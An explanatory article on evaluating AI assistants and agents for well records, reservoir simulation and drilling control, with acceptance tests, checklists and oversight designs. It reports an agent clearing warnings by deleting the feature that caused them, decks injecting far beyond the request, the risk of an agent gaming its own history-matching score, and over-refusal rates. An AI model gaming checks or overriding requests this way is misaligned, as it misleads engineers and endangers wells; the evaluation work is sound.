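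Sometimes the files don't contain the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after the date of the documents they could search. In 17.1 percent of cases without a search, the models responded that they did not have the answer. One search raised the rate to 56.4 percent, but it fell to 46.4 percent when the models could search again, perhaps because additional loosely related text makes an answer look better supported. Larger and newer models were not reliably better at reporting that they lacked an answer.

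Some models answered that the new feature did not exist. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error because the models had no way to verify it. The same mistake would matter in well records. If an assistant finds no pressure test but reports that nobody ran one, an engineer who would otherwise look for the missing file may stop searching.

Calculation is a separate weakness. *PetroBench* has few calculation questions. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tested agents on 17 general datasets, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, was right on its first attempt 57 percent of the time.

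### An acceptance test from the company's own files

A company can test all of this with about 60 questions. An engineer who knows the files should write the questions, with the correct answers and the documents that support them, and keep the questions and answers from the supplier until the test. The examples below are invented.

| Questions | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 about a single record | What mud weight did the crew use at 2,000 metres in A-4 T2? (The files also cover A-4, the original hole.) | The value from A-4 T2, with its date and unit |
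| 10 that need many records | List every mud loss in A-4 during 2019. | Every event on the engineer's list and no others |
| 10 about revised documents | What pressure does the casing test require? (Revision C has replaced revision B.) | The value in revision C; a few questions should ask for revision B by name |
| 10 with mixed units | How much mud did A-4 lose in March? (One report uses cubic metres and another uses barrels.) | The correct total in a stated unit |
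| 10 without an answer | What was the result of the rock-strength test in A-7? (The engineer has removed the report from the test copy.) | No result found, without a claim that nobody ran the test |

Some of the unanswerable questions should be about wells the company never drilled. The assistant may say that such a well doesn't exist only if it cites a complete list of the company's wells.

Retrieval, calculation and citation need separate scores. Suppose the mixed-units question draws on two reports, one recording a loss of 12 cubic metres and the other a loss of 30 barrels. The correct total is about 16.8 cubic metres. If the assistant finds and cites both reports but answers "42 cubic metres", it passes on retrieval and citation and fails on calculation. The supplier then knows to fix the unit conversion rather than the search.

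The tester scores retrieval by checking the log to see which documents and revisions the assistant opened, because a correct answer can come from a lucky guess. If the search failed, the tester supplies the right records and asks again to score the calculation fairly. To score citations, someone opens each source and checks that it supports the statement. The TADI answer about drilling phases would have failed this check. ATHENA makes the check quicker by giving a page number and a short quotation for each source.

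The questions should include the background that engineers normally give. Thakur and colleagues tested ten models on questions with and without background, and all ten were better at admitting ignorance without it, so leaving it out would make the assistant look better than it is. The tester should also run each question at least three times, because the answers can vary, and have engineers answer the same questions with the company's existing search tool for comparison.

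The company sets the pass marks before the test. It might allow no answers from the wrong well and no superseded values presented as current. It might also require the assistant to recognise at least nine of the ten unanswerable questions. It also needs to limit unnecessary refusals, for example to three of the 50 answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested one small model trained to decline, which correctly declined 89.3 percent of unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6 percent of answerable ones.

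A test of sixty questions can expose common faults, but estimating the rate of rare errors takes a much larger sample. The company should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the document indexing. The test checks whether the assistant can find and report what is in the files, so an assistant that also drafts drilling plans needs different checks.

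## Checking agents that build and edit reservoir models

An agent that prepares reservoir simulations can find every record it needs and still build the wrong model. Reviewers can't check its results against known answers, because engineers run simulations to learn things the files don't contain. Reviewers have to check how the agent built the model and whether it simulated what the engineers asked for.

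### From a request to a finished run

An agent that builds or edits a reservoir model reads the request, writes or edits the input deck, runs the simulator, repairs any errors and judges the result. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes JutulGPT, an agent from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF that works this way with the open-source simulator JutulDarcy.

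In one test, the team asked the agent to model ten years of water injection into a reservoir with three rock layers, 300,000 grid cells, four injection wells and three producers. They deliberately left out several properties, including porosity and fluid viscosity. Before writing any code, the agent asked for the missing values and proposed a default for each, with a reason. It then searched the simulator's documentation and wrote the model. An automatic check found no errors in the code, but the simulator rejected it, and the agent needed several rounds of edits before the run finished.

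The JutulDarcy simulator completes a run only if its equations converge and mass-balance errors stay within tolerance. Lie and colleagues therefore treat a finished run as evidence that the model obeys the governing equations. This is much more informative than knowing that the code didn't crash, but the simulator can't check whether the model is the one the engineer wanted.

In a simpler test, the team asked for one run with favourable displacement and one with unfavourable displacement. Displacement is favourable when the injected water flows less easily than the oil and so pushes it fairly evenly. When the water flows more easily, it tends to run ahead of the oil and reach the producing well early. The agent's recorded reasoning wrongly described thin water pushing thick oil as the favourable case, but its later explanation was correct. If the agent had swapped the labels on the two runs,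 JutulDarcy would still have completed both, because both are physically possible.

### Dividing the work between the model and fixed code

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) splits this work between a language model and code that follows fixed rules. The three Stanford researchers simulated carbon dioxide storage with GEOS, another open-source simulator. Their wells mostly inject gas instead of producing oil, but writing the input deck raises the same problems.

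| Step | Language model | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Extracts the geometry, fluids, well controls and duration | Retrieves documentation and similar decks |
| Write the deck | Writes the parts that no construction rule covers | Builds the other parts, converts units, calculates starting pressures and well controls |
| Run the simulator | Nothing | Starts GEOS and collects its output |
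| Repair errors | Diagnoses the failure and proposes an edit if no standard fix applies | Applies standard fixes, rejects harmful edits, limits the number of attempts |
| Judge the result | May write a summary | Checks the result against physical laws and the request, then accepts or withholds it |

They tested this split on two problems. In one, a plume of carbon dioxide rises through a water-filled rock layer. In the other, one well injects while another produces. Four versions of the system each made ten attempts at each problem, for 80 attempts in total, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the decks in all of them. Each version in the table adds something to the one above it.

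| Version | Decks in a valid format | Simulations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation, examples and written instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With rules that tidy the deck | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With rules that calculate the starting state and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A valid deck contains only the elements and settings that GEOS allows, in the right places. A simulation was accepted only if its deck was valid and it finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request, all without human help.

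Documentation solved the problem of formatting input for GEOS, which has roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes, but it didn't produce the right physical setup. In the third version, all ten plume decks failed to reproduce the requested starting pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well decks set the well pressures wrongly relative to the pressure in the rock, and the tenth stopped at a pressure limit. Setting these values takes routine calculations, like the mud pressure formula earlier, and fixed code does them the same way every time.

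The tidying rules were also necessary, although they seem useless in the table. Taverniers and colleagues ran 20 saved decks with the calculation rules switched on. GEOS completed acceptable simulations for 9 without tidying and for all 20 with it. The 11 failures all stopped before the first time step, mostly because the deck lacked a pressure calculation that the well controls depended on.

A perfect score in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 84 percent. More importantly, the researchers used these same two problems while developing the rules, so the score is weak evidence of performance on a reservoir with features the rules don't cover. They also tested only one model for writing decks, and a stronger one might need less help. A buyer should ask for results on cases the developers had never seen.

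Taverniers and colleagues also tried a harder case with three faults (fractures along which rock can slip). The system went from a written request to a checked result in 10.9 minutes, and the stored carbon dioxide was within 0.4 kg of the requested 60 million kg. But this was a single run in which none of the faults slipped or opened, so it didn't test how well the setup handles a moving fault.

Oil companies have reason to copy this division of work. JPT describes a well-modelling agent at ONGC, India's state-controlled oil company, that checks the input data and asks for anything missing. It then builds the model using an in-house code library, which handles components such as the well's geometry and fluids.

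### Repairing errors without damaging the deck

An agent can remove a warning by removing the feature that caused it. While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues saw the agent rewrite a whole input deck to remove warnings about scheduled events. This cleared the warnings but also deleted the event that drove the calculation, and GEOS exited without taking any time steps.

They then limited what a repair could change. When the system works on a deck supplied by a user, the model must name the exact setting or component it wants to edit. Fixed code applies the edit to a copy and rejects it if any required content is missing. After a set number of attempts, the system passes the problem to a person.

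To test the system's repair function, the researchers made three faulty decks from two working ones, putting one defect in each. They broke a reference to a well's controls, deleted a table describing how easily gas flows through the rock, and broke a reference to the part of the simulator that calculates rock deformation. All three decks failed with repair switched off. With repair on, the system fixed each deck with one edit and left the two original decks unchanged. For the rock deformation deck, the repaired simulation matched the original in all 495 comparisons of pressure, stress and displacement.

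This is good evidence that the restrictions protect the rest of the deck. It doesn't show how often the agent can repair an unfamiliar error, because the researchers chose defects that matched repairs the system already supported. All three defects also stopped the simulator. A defect that lets the run finish produces no error message, so the system has to detect it some other way before repairing it.

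### Physics checks and fidelity checks

One request to the Stanford system was to inject carbon dioxide at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, then monitor the reservoir without injecting until day 3,650. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the requested amount is

2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg.

During development, the model wrote decks that injected 5 or 10 kg per second and kept injecting after the stop date. If such a deck injects 10 kg per second for all 3,650 days, it stores

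10 × 3,650 × 86,400 = 3,153,600,000 kg,

which is 12.5 times the requested amount. It still passes a physics check for conservation of mass, because the increase in stored carbon dioxide equals the amount injected. It fails a fidelity check, because 3.15 billion kg is plainly not the 252 million requested.

Taverniers and colleagues responded by having fixed code write the injection schedule. They also added checks on the rate and dates in the deck and on the mass stored when injection stops and afterwards. Five new runs passed every check, with a median run time of 2.4 minutes.

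The simulator's input deck and its output need separate checks. Suppose an engineer requests injection at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, but the agent writes a deck that injects 5 kg per second for 584 days. Both schedules store 252,288,000 kg, and the total stays constant during monitoring, so a check of the stored mass finds nothing wrong. But the faster injection could raise the reservoir pressure much more, which matters if the engineer wants to know whether the rock will crack. Catching this error requires comparing the deck's rate and dates with the request.

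The researchers also tested which defects get through when nobody checks the deck first. They put seven defects, one at a time, into a working deck and ran it directly in the simulator, GEOS. Four made GEOS stop at the start. The deck with a porosity of 1.8, which is impossible because pore space can't exceed the rock's total volume, ran to the end but failed the physics checks afterwards.

The other two defects passed. The first was a negative density for the solid rock, which the final check missed because it covered only fluid density. The complete system catches this before the run. The second gave the storage rock's permeability to the caprock, the tight layer above it that keeps the gas from rising. The results matched those of the correct deck over the period simulated, but in a longer run the gas might reach the caprock and pass through it.

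The caprock error is harder to catch because the permeability is a reasonable value in the wrong layer. A check has to compare each layer's value with the one the engineer requested for that layer. One of the Stanford system's fidelity checks is much looser and passes if any permeability in the deck is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. If the engineer requests a permeability of 100 millidarcies, the check passes if a value of 10 or 1,000 appears anywhere in the deck. Taverniers and colleagues intend this check only to catch copying and unit errors, but a buyer who hears that a deck "passed its fidelity checks" should ask what each check compares.

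Numerical settings can also change the results. In another test, the researchers increased the first time step from 1,000 seconds to 1 million seconds (about 12 days) and switched off a feature that helps the solver converge. The simulation passed its physics checks, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.6 percent, exceeding the 1 percent limit.

The Stanford team tested whether a language model could catch the remaining errors by reviewing 12 defective decks and 12 matching sound ones. The AI reviewer found all 12 defects, but it also sent 11 of the 12 sound decks to a human. If 10 decks in every 100 had such a defect, it would flag all 10 and about 82 sound ones, so engineers would still have to check nearly every deck. It also changed an unrelated setting in one of the decks it corrected. The reviewer fell short of the minimum scores the team had set beforehand, so the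 team left it out of its main tests.

### Choices that nobody made

A fidelity check needs a stated value for comparison, but some values in a simulation come from defaults that nobody considered. Lie and colleagues found an example by asking JutulGPT to describe its finished three-layer model as detailed rebuilding instructions, as a technical report and as a short journal-style summary. They gave each description to a fresh agent and asked it to rebuild the model from that description alone.

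All three rebuilt models ran and behaved plausibly, but none matched the original exactly. The agent with the detailed instructions used the same random seed but drew the random numbers in a different order, so individual cells had different permeabilities. The agent with the technical report treated the fluids as incompressible. In its model, the water sank quickly beneath the oil and ran along the bottom layer, while the original had a more mixed pattern. The agent with the short summary also treated the fluids as incompressible. It put the producers in different places and gave the reservoir a different shape, which changed the pore volume and therefore how much water the wells had to inject.

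The original agent called a function that made the fluids compressible by default. *Talking to your simulator* (Lie, Torben and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's log of assumptions had no entry for this because it records only the agent's own decisions, not the defaults it inherits. The paper proposes a checklist of every choice that a simulator leaves to defaults, and the agent must either record each one or ask about it. The Stanford system records the defaults that its fixed code supplies, but it can't tell whether a value written by the language model came from the request or was a guess.

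Human modellers have similar trouble. In a carbon dioxide storage benchmark, 18 teams simulated the same problem from an unusually detailed description. Unreported choices in setting up the models affected the results at least as much as the computational choices the teams documented. An engineer therefore needs the files and the simulator version to repeat an agent's simulation, because a written description will leave things out.

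### Editing a model to match its history

In history matching, the agent may also change the description of the rock, which leaves more room for error. Song, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Subsurface Model Programming*, tested this at China National Petroleum Corporation's research institute. They asked two OpenAI models to read and edit simulation files directly, without a separate optimisation program. They ran four experiments:

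| Reservoir | AI model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial field with three wells, 1,146 active cells | GPT-6 Astra | Work out from the deck which wells and sands connect | Correct on all reported items |
| PUNQ-S3, 1,761 active cells | GPT-6 Astra | Edit the rock once to match 16.5 years of production | Average water-cut error down from 7.23 to 2.03 percentage points |
| Part of SPE10, 3,000 active cells | GPT-6 Astra | Choose well locations and pressures for ten years, in five rounds | Best plan produced 1.795 million cubic metres of oil |
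| UNISIM-IV, 72,267 active cells | GPT-6.1 Sol | Edit the rock in five rounds to match 2,891 days of production | Combined error down from 37.98 to 11.62 percent |

The first experiment tested only whether GPT-6 Astra could read the text of a deck, without drawing or analysis tools. It correctly identified that two wells were connected through the upper sand and a third was cut off from both, even though one of the connected wells also opened into a lower sand.

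For PUNQ-S3, the model changed only 54 cells and cut the average error in water cut, the share of water in the liquid a well produces, by 71.9 percent. That average hides large differences between wells. Because it is calculated from squared errors, the worst well dominates, and one well, PRO-4, accounted for about three quarters of the original squared error. Correcting PRO-4 alone would have reduced the average error by 47 percent. At another well, PRO-15, the water-cut error rose by 120 percent, from 0.62 to 1.37 percentage points, which is still small, and the match to oil production improved greatly. An engineer might accept that trade, but only after seeing the results for each well.

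In the SPE10 experiment, the AI model's best plan produced 8.9 percent more oil than the best plan from 25 runs of particle swarm optimisation, a search method that moves a group of trial plans toward the best ones found so far. The comparison favours the AI model because the search had to set 28 numbers in only 25 runs, and Song and colleagues write that such methods typically need hundreds or thousands. The AI model could also read the permeability map before choosing its first plan, whereas the search had only the results of its trial runs. A fairer test would give the search several hundred runs and include an experienced engineer with the same map.

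The model's five successive plans produced 1.375, 1.569, 1.795, 1.704 and 1.740 million cubic metres. The third produced the most, so a company should keep and compare every plan instead of taking the last one. The simulator also scored the plans on the same permeability map that the model had read. The best plan put its production wells in the high-permeability channels on that map, and in a real field the map could be wrong.

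UNISIM-IV is the largest of the four models and the closest to ordinary engineering work. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote its own scripts to trace how water moved between wells, and it reversed some of its edits when they brought water to a producer too early. In the last round, it lowered the porosity of 1,120 cells between an injector and producer P16, so that the water had less space to fill and arrived sooner. Water reached P16 on day 1,747 in the starting model and day 1,465 in the final model, compared with day 1,358 in the production history.

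These results suggest that the newest models can diagnose a mismatch and make a sensible edit after very few simulations. Song and colleagues published their inputs, edits and outputs, so anyone can check this. But they report only one series of runs per experiment, and a language model may propose different edits if the experiment is repeated. PUNQ-S3 and SPE10 have been public for about 25 years, so the models may have seen descriptions or solutions in training. The artificial field partly avoids this problem, but it is the easiest test.

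Other developers divide the work among several agents. In history matching, one agent might compare the production curves, another propose changes to the model's rock properties and a third run the simulator. NVIDIA describes a multi-agent system for choosing well locations in which engineers approve a plan before the agents launch hundreds of simulation jobs. Because one approval covers so many runs, the engineer should first check one complete deck for mistakes that will appear in all the others. In history matching, the agent that proposes the edits should have no control over how the system scores them, because it could improve its score by giving less weight to a well that is hard to match.

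### One history can fit many reservoirs

Song and colleagues measured how well the edited models reproduced production over the same years that had guided the edits. They report no forecast tested against held-back data. Without one, nobody can tell whether the agent found the real channel between two wells or made a different edit that also matches when the water arrived.

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Water flows from an injector to a producer through a buried channel 1,000 metres long and 10 metres thick. Engineers know that the well injects 200 cubic metres a day and that water reached the producer after 1,000 days. If the water pushes everything else out of its way, the channel must hold 200,000 cubic metres of fluid. Two very different channels fit:

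| | Narrow channel | Wide channel |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 100 metres | 200 metres |
| Porosity | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| Space for fluid | 200,000 cubic metres | 200,000 cubic metres |
| Permeability | 400 millidarcies | 200 millidarcies |

The wide channel has half the permeability but twice the area for flow, so the pressure difference between the wells is also the same. Both models match the arrival time and the pressures perfectly. If the company plans a new well 70 metres from the centre of the channel, the well will hit the channel in the wide model, where it extends 100 metres to each side, but miss it in the narrow model, where it extends only 50 metres.

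*Analysis of history matching and production forecast using a theoretical reservoir model* (Maschio, 2016) found the same effect in simulations. Maschio made three groups of models that matched the past production of an artificial reservoir equally well, then added a new production well and ran the models forward. The first group's forecasts of water production included the true result. The second group's forecasts differed considerably from it, and the third group's were completely different.

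A better search method doesn't remove this problem. *Physics-Constrained Soft Actor-Critic for Simulator-in-the-Loop Petroleum Reservoir History Matching* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning with a reward for matching production and staying physically plausible. The narrow and wide channels would score equally on both criteria. History matching is still worth doing because it rules out many plainly wrong models. SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, warns that a good match doesn't ensure a reliable forecast, but considers it reckless to forecast without a reasonable match.

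The most direct test is to hide part of the history from the agent and have it predict that part. In the UNISIM-IV experiment, the agent could have matched the first 2,000 days and then predicted the other 891. *A Deep-Learning-Based Geological Parameterization for History Matching Complex Models* (2018) used a similar split, matching the first 1,000 days of a 2,000-day simulation. Hiding data is harder with a public benchmark, because the later years may already be in the language model's training data. This test would also help clarify the accuracy claim for ENERGYai's subsurface agents.

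Even this test can miss an error that has had no effect yet. Both channel models would pass it, since they behave identically until someone drills the new well. Engineers therefore keep several models that fit the history and run the same plan through all of them. The 2018 study kept 30, and JPT's *History matching and forecasting* describes using several matched models as increasingly common in industry. An agent could be very useful for this, because it can build many alternatives quickly. The engineer should ask it for models with different geology, since 30 small variations on the narrow channel would all miss the wide one.

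The models then give a range of forecasts. Companies often state it as P10 to P90, with a 10 percent chance that the result falls below the range and a 10 percent chance that it falls above. According to *Production forecasting optimistic and overconfident*, a study of operators in Norway, about 80 percent of actual results should fall inside such ranges. If far fewer do, the forecasters are overconfident. A company can check this only if it saves its forecasts and compares them with later production.

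### A review checklist for engineers

The reviewer should work through these steps in order and send the model back as soon as one fails, because a forecast is hardly worth studying if the deck describes the wrong wells.

1. **Write the request as numbers.** List the wells, dates, rates, pressure limits and the decision that depends on the result. Do this before reading the agent's summary.
2. **Compare the deck with that list.** Check the units, each well's opening and closing dates, and the properties of each rock layer. Compare the wells with field records too, which would expose the closed injector in the earlier example.
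3. **Ask where the other values came from.** The agent should list the values it assumed and the simulator defaults it used. Confirm any that could change the decision, such as fluid compressibility.
4. **Read every edit.** Use file-comparison software to find all changes since the last approved deck, including deletions. A geologist should decide whether each change to the rock is reasonable.
5. **Check the run.** Confirm that it reached the requested end date, read the warnings and check the mass balance. Repeat it with smaller time steps and see whether the answer changes materially.
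6. **Compare the output with the request.** Calculate the total injection by hand from the requested rates and dates. Make sure the wells stayed within their limits throughout.
7. **Examine the history match well by well.** Look at pressure as well as oil and water, and find out why any well got worse.
8. **Test a forecast on hidden data.** Keep the last part of the production history from the agent during matching. Compare its forecast with a simple one, such as continuing the recent trend.
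9. **Run the plan through several matched models.** Include different explanations of the geology and report the range of results. If the plan works in only some of the models, find out what measurement would tell them apart.
10. **Save what someone else needs to repeat the work.** Keep the deck and all its companion files, the simulator and AI model versions, the agent's log and the forecast. Have another engineer rerun the simulation from those files before anyone uses it to place a well or passes its pressures to the drilling team.

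## Checking agents that plan or control drilling

Once the drilling team has those pressures, an AI agent can use them to draft the well plan, advise the driller, or control the machinery.

Announcements of "automated drilling" often don't make clear what is being automated, because the term can also mean robots that handle pipe. Dang (2026), in *Exxon turns to automated drilling in the Permian*, reported that ExxonMobil had two automated rigs among more than 30 in the Permian Basin, the biggest US oilfield, and wanted to automate half the fleet by 2028. On these rigs, robotic arms position and connect the pipe while a contractor operates them from a screen. This takes people off the rig floor, where about a third of significant drilling injuries happen, according to an Exxon executive, but it provides no evidence about software that decides how fast to drill.

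### What each agent can reach

The driller's main settings are the weight on the bit, the rotation speed and the flow of mud from the pumps. Together with the rock, they determine the rate of penetration, which is how fast the hole gets deeper.

| Job | What the agent reads | What it changes | Limits enforced by other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a well plan | Records of nearby wells, pressure forecasts, rock strength | A document with casing depths, mud weights and the order of work | None; people and separate calculations have to find the errors |
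| Advising on drilling parameters | Rig sensors, measurements from near the bit, the approved plan | What the driller sees on a screen | The rig's control system can refuse an unsafe command from the driller |
| Controlling the machinery | The same data, plus the state of each machine | Set points for pumps, rotation, weight on bit or pipe movement | The control system's limits and the driller's override; the blowout preventer remains a separate barrier |

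The limits in the last two rows form a safe operating envelope. D-WIS's *Drilling Process Protection*, part of an industry effort to standardise drilling automation interfaces, describes how the rig's control system combines limits that protect the well with limits that protect the machines, and applies them to both human and automated commands. One such limit covers the speed of the pipe, because pulling it up too fast can cause swabbing, in which suction draws fluid from the rock into the well.

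An envelope is only as reliable as the pressures used to set it. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from the Norwegian research institute NORCE that tests each combination of settings against the pore, collapse and fracture pressures before using it. The system also limits the size of each change and normally alters one setting at a time. But if the pore pressure in the file is wrong, the software can keep the well within the wrong pressure limits. An approver should find out where the envelope's pressures come from and whether the agent can edit them.

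Advisory programs on the same rig can also give the driller conflicting recommendations. Whitfield (2025), in *North Sea pilot shows potential for interoperability between different automation systems*, describes Halliburton's solution, an "orchestrator" that merges the programs' recommendations into one map of safe settings. The driller can change which goal takes priority. Halliburton's Oddbjørn Kvammen said that without such coordination "you will have a very confused driller". However, merging the recommendations can hide disagreements between programs, which are sometimes the first sign of a bad sensor. The screen should show these disagreements as well as the merged result.

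### A mud weight from the wrong well

Planning errors deserve the most attention from a reviewer because no machine stands behind the document to refuse them. The following well is illustrative. At a vertical depth of 10,000 feet, its pore pressure is 5,100 psi, and the correct plan uses mud of 10.0 pounds per gallon:

0.052 × 10.0 × 10,000 = 5,200 psi

That is 100 psi more than the pore pressure. A planning agent searches the records of offset wells, which are earlier wells nearby, and carries over a mud weight of 9.7 from the wrong one:

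0.052 × 9.7 × 10,000 = 5,044 psi

At 9.7 pounds per gallon, the mud's pressure is now 56 psi below the pore pressure, which risks a kick. The lowest weight that balances the pore pressure is about 9.81 pounds per gallon, so an error of about 0.1 is enough to make the plan dangerous. A reviewer could miss it, because 9.7 looks ordinary and the citation leads to a real report in which 9.7 was correct for a different well.

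Several sensible-looking checks would also miss the error. Repeating the multiplication only confirms that a mud weight of 9.7 gives 5,044 psi. Comparing that pressure with the pore pressure in the draft fails if the agent took both the mud weight and the pore pressure from the same wrong well. If the pore pressure there was 4,950 psi, the draft shows a margin of 94 psi, close to the correct plan's 100 psi. Weighing the mud on the rig doesn't reveal the error either, because the mud matches the planned 9.7.

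The check that works takes the mud weight from the draft and the pore pressure from the approved pressure forecast for this well. The geologists own that file, and the agent had no part in producing it and can't write to it. A short piece of fixed code compares 5,044 with 5,100 and rejects the plan. The check doesn't depend on which well the agent confused, so it would catch a typing error or a mix-up of units equally well.

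The code should make the comparison at every depth where the hole is open, since a plan can be safe at the bottom and unsafe higher up. At 8,000 feet, the 10.0-pound mud exerts 4,160 psi. If a sand layer there has a pore pressure of 4,200 psi, the "correct" plan fails too.

The code should also require a margin above the pore pressure. Suppose pulling the pipe lowers the pressure at the bottom by 120 psi. With 10.0-pound mud, the pressure falls from 5,200 to 5,080 psi, which is below the pore pressure. A required margin of 150 psi would raise the minimum mud weight to about 10.1 pounds. The code must then also test the upper limit with the pumps running, because the heavier mud could fracture the rock.

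This check can't detect a wrong forecast, which was the problem at Frade. The last defence before the blowout preventer is therefore a physical test on the rig, in which the crew stops the pumps and watches whether the well flows. As in the earlier pressure example, friction from pumping can hide mud that is too light until the pumps stop.

### NORCE's three scenarios

Researchers at NORCE, including senior researcher Rodica Mihai, have used three "what if" scenarios to explore how errors like this might play out. Havtil summarises their article, *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*. The scenarios are thought experiments, so they show how an accident could develop but not how often it would happen.

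In the first scenario, an autonomous system drills in real time and makes decisions from uncertain data. The driller can't see how uncertain the data are, so has trouble stepping in soon enough. Bad drilling data are common enough to make this realistic. At an industry conference in August, the consultant John de Wardt cited a 2014 study of six rigs in which about 24 percent of the drilling data were inaccurate (Whitfield, 2026, *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop, says industry panel*). The bad data included mud tank volumes, one of the main signs of a kick. Six rigs are a small sample and the industry has worked on the problem since, but de Wardt said the data were still too inaccurate for automation and AI.

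In the second scenario, AI runs a managed pressure drilling system and an operator supervises. In this kind of drilling, the crew seals the top of the annulus and sends the returning mud through a choke, an adjustable valve. Closing the choke adds pressure to the well within moments, whereas changing the mud takes hours. If the screen doesn't show the basis for the AI's decisions, the operator can lose track of the state of the well.

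The invented well shows what is at stake. With managed pressure drilling, a team could use the 9.7-pound mud on purpose and add 150 psi with the choke:

5,044 + 150 = 5,194 psi

This is 94 psi above the pore pressure, so the well is under control. If the choke opens by mistake, the pressure falls back to 5,044 psi and the well can flow. The operator then needs to know at once whether the choke moved because of a decision by the AI, a sensor failure or a change in the well.

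World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026) describes a deepwater exploration well where one closed-loop system coordinated the rig equipment, steering and managed pressure controls. Halliburton said the system maintained pressure control throughout. This result comes from a single well, and World Oil doesn't mention any test with a failed choke or sensor.

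In the third scenario, a planning tool based on a language model generates a plan with errors, and people who don't understand the model's limitations misuse it. The copied mud weight is one such error. A warning label on the tool would help little, because a user can know that language models make mistakes and still have no way of spotting this one.

Mihai mainly recommends giving each person the information that suits their job. People operating the system need to see what it is doing and how uncertain it is, while those in more supervisory roles need to know its limitations. She also wants the amount of information kept small enough to be useful, and asks how software could automatically flag disagreements between suppliers' systems. The scenarios don't test whether any particular screen meets these design requirements.

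### How an autonomous driller weighs risk

Cayeux and colleagues distinguish automation, which controls a system, from autonomy, which can also respond to unexpected situations. Their autonomous system repeatedly chooses between drilling on (perhaps more slowly), cleaning the hole by moving the pipe up and down while pumping and rotating, and stopping to measure friction in the hole. It picks the series of actions with the shortest expected time to the end of the section:

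expected time = time for the actions + sum of (probability of each incident × time to fix it)

Suppose fast drilling takes 20 hours with a 10 percent chance of stuck pipe, which takes 50 hours to free. The expected time is 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 25 hours. Slower drilling takes 22 hours and cuts the chance to 2 percent, for an expected time of 23 hours. The system therefore slows down without needing a separate rule for caution. In tests on a simulated rig, Cayeux and colleagues found that it drilled aggressively when the operation ran smoothly and more cautiously when hole conditions worsened.

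This works well for stuck pipe, where the main harm is lost time, but it would work poorly for a kick. If a decision adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a kick that takes 48 hours to deal with, the formula adds only 0.048 hours, or about three minutes, to the decision's expected time. No drilling manager would accept that risk to save a few minutes, because the harm from a kick that turns into a blowout isn't measured in hours. The pressure limits therefore have to be kept out of the formula and treated as limits the system may never exceed, as they are in the NORCE system. Anyone approving an "optimising" agent should ask which dangers it can trade off against other goals and which it must always avoid.

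The NORCE study also excluded managed pressure drilling, well control and pulling the whole drill string out of the hole. NORCE has since tested the system outside simulation, and reports that it drilled 500 metres at the full-scale Ullrigg test rig without human intervention. A test site with known rock is a good place to show that the machinery carries out the software's commands, but results there provide little evidence of how the system would handle a kick in an unfamiliar reservoir.

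### Safe Mode Management

Every automated system eventually meets something it can't handle and has to hand back control. The simplest design switches the automation off and leaves the driller in charge. Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, interviewed 27 people involved in two automated drilling projects and heard that when a system reached its operating limits, it turned itself off, and the operator had to decide what to do next with a poor picture of the situation. This handover comes at a bad time, because pipe is moving and pumps are running at settings the driller didn't choose.

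The other simple design stops everything, which is the right response for many machines on land, but a well keeps changing after the machines stop. When the pumps stop, the friction pressure disappears, and a well with little margin may begin to flow. Rock cuttings carried by the mud can settle around the pipe, and pipe that lies still against porous rock can stick to it. Cayeux and colleagues slow the pumps gradually because the momentum of the mud can otherwise cause large pressure swings at the bottom of the well.

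Safe Mode Management is a method for avoiding both outcomes. It works in five steps:

1. **Follow the operation.** One module continuously records the state of the well and what the rig is doing, such as drilling or starting the pumps.
2. **Detect a failure.** The trigger can be a lost connection, failed hardware, or an attempt to recover from a drilling problem that didn't work.
3. **Choose actions for that moment.** A second module selects a response that suits the current operation.
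4. **Hold a safe state.** The control system puts the machines into that state and keeps them there. D-WIS says this should last at least a few tens of seconds.
5. **Hand over.** The driller looks at the well, works out what happened and takes manual control.

The third step is difficult because an action that is safe in one situation can be harmful in another. If the automation loses its connection during normal drilling, for example, a suitable response might be to lift the bit off the bottom, turn the pipe slowly and keep the pumps steady. But if cuttings have blocked the annulus when the connection is lost, steady pumping would build up pressure below the blockage and might crack the rock. For that case, Cayeux and colleagues describe a procedure that cuts the pump rate to a preset value, lifts the bit and monitors the pressure. It then either stops the pumps or calculates a flow rate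 the well can withstand.

Safe mode has to run in the rig's own control system, because a failure that disabled the agent could also disable a safe mode running in the agent's software. A buyer can test this by disconnecting the agent and checking that safe mode still works.

The holding period can also be too short for the driller to notice a problem in the well. A few tens of seconds is enough to sit up, read the screen and take hold of the controls, but in the earlier kick example, the extra fluid took four minutes to show in the tanks. A driller could therefore accept control of a well that had been flowing for three minutes with no sign of it on the tank display. The handover screen should show the last several minutes of flow and pressure, along with the reason for the failure, so that the driller doesn't have to reconstruct them.

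### What the field results measure

Suppliers and operators have published many results from automated drilling, nearly all of them about speed. Every figure in the table comes from the companies involved.

| Project | Wells | Share under automatic control | Interventions | Result and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLB and Equinor, Brazil | 5 | 99% of one 2.6 km section | No figure | 60% faster drilling; baseline unclear |
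| SLB, offshore campaign | 12 | 85% in the first two wells | "Far fewer" than with people, no figure | 25% faster than advisory mode, 48% faster than manual |
| Halliburton, US Permian Basin | No figure | No figure | "Reduced", no figure | 20% faster than human-led drilling |
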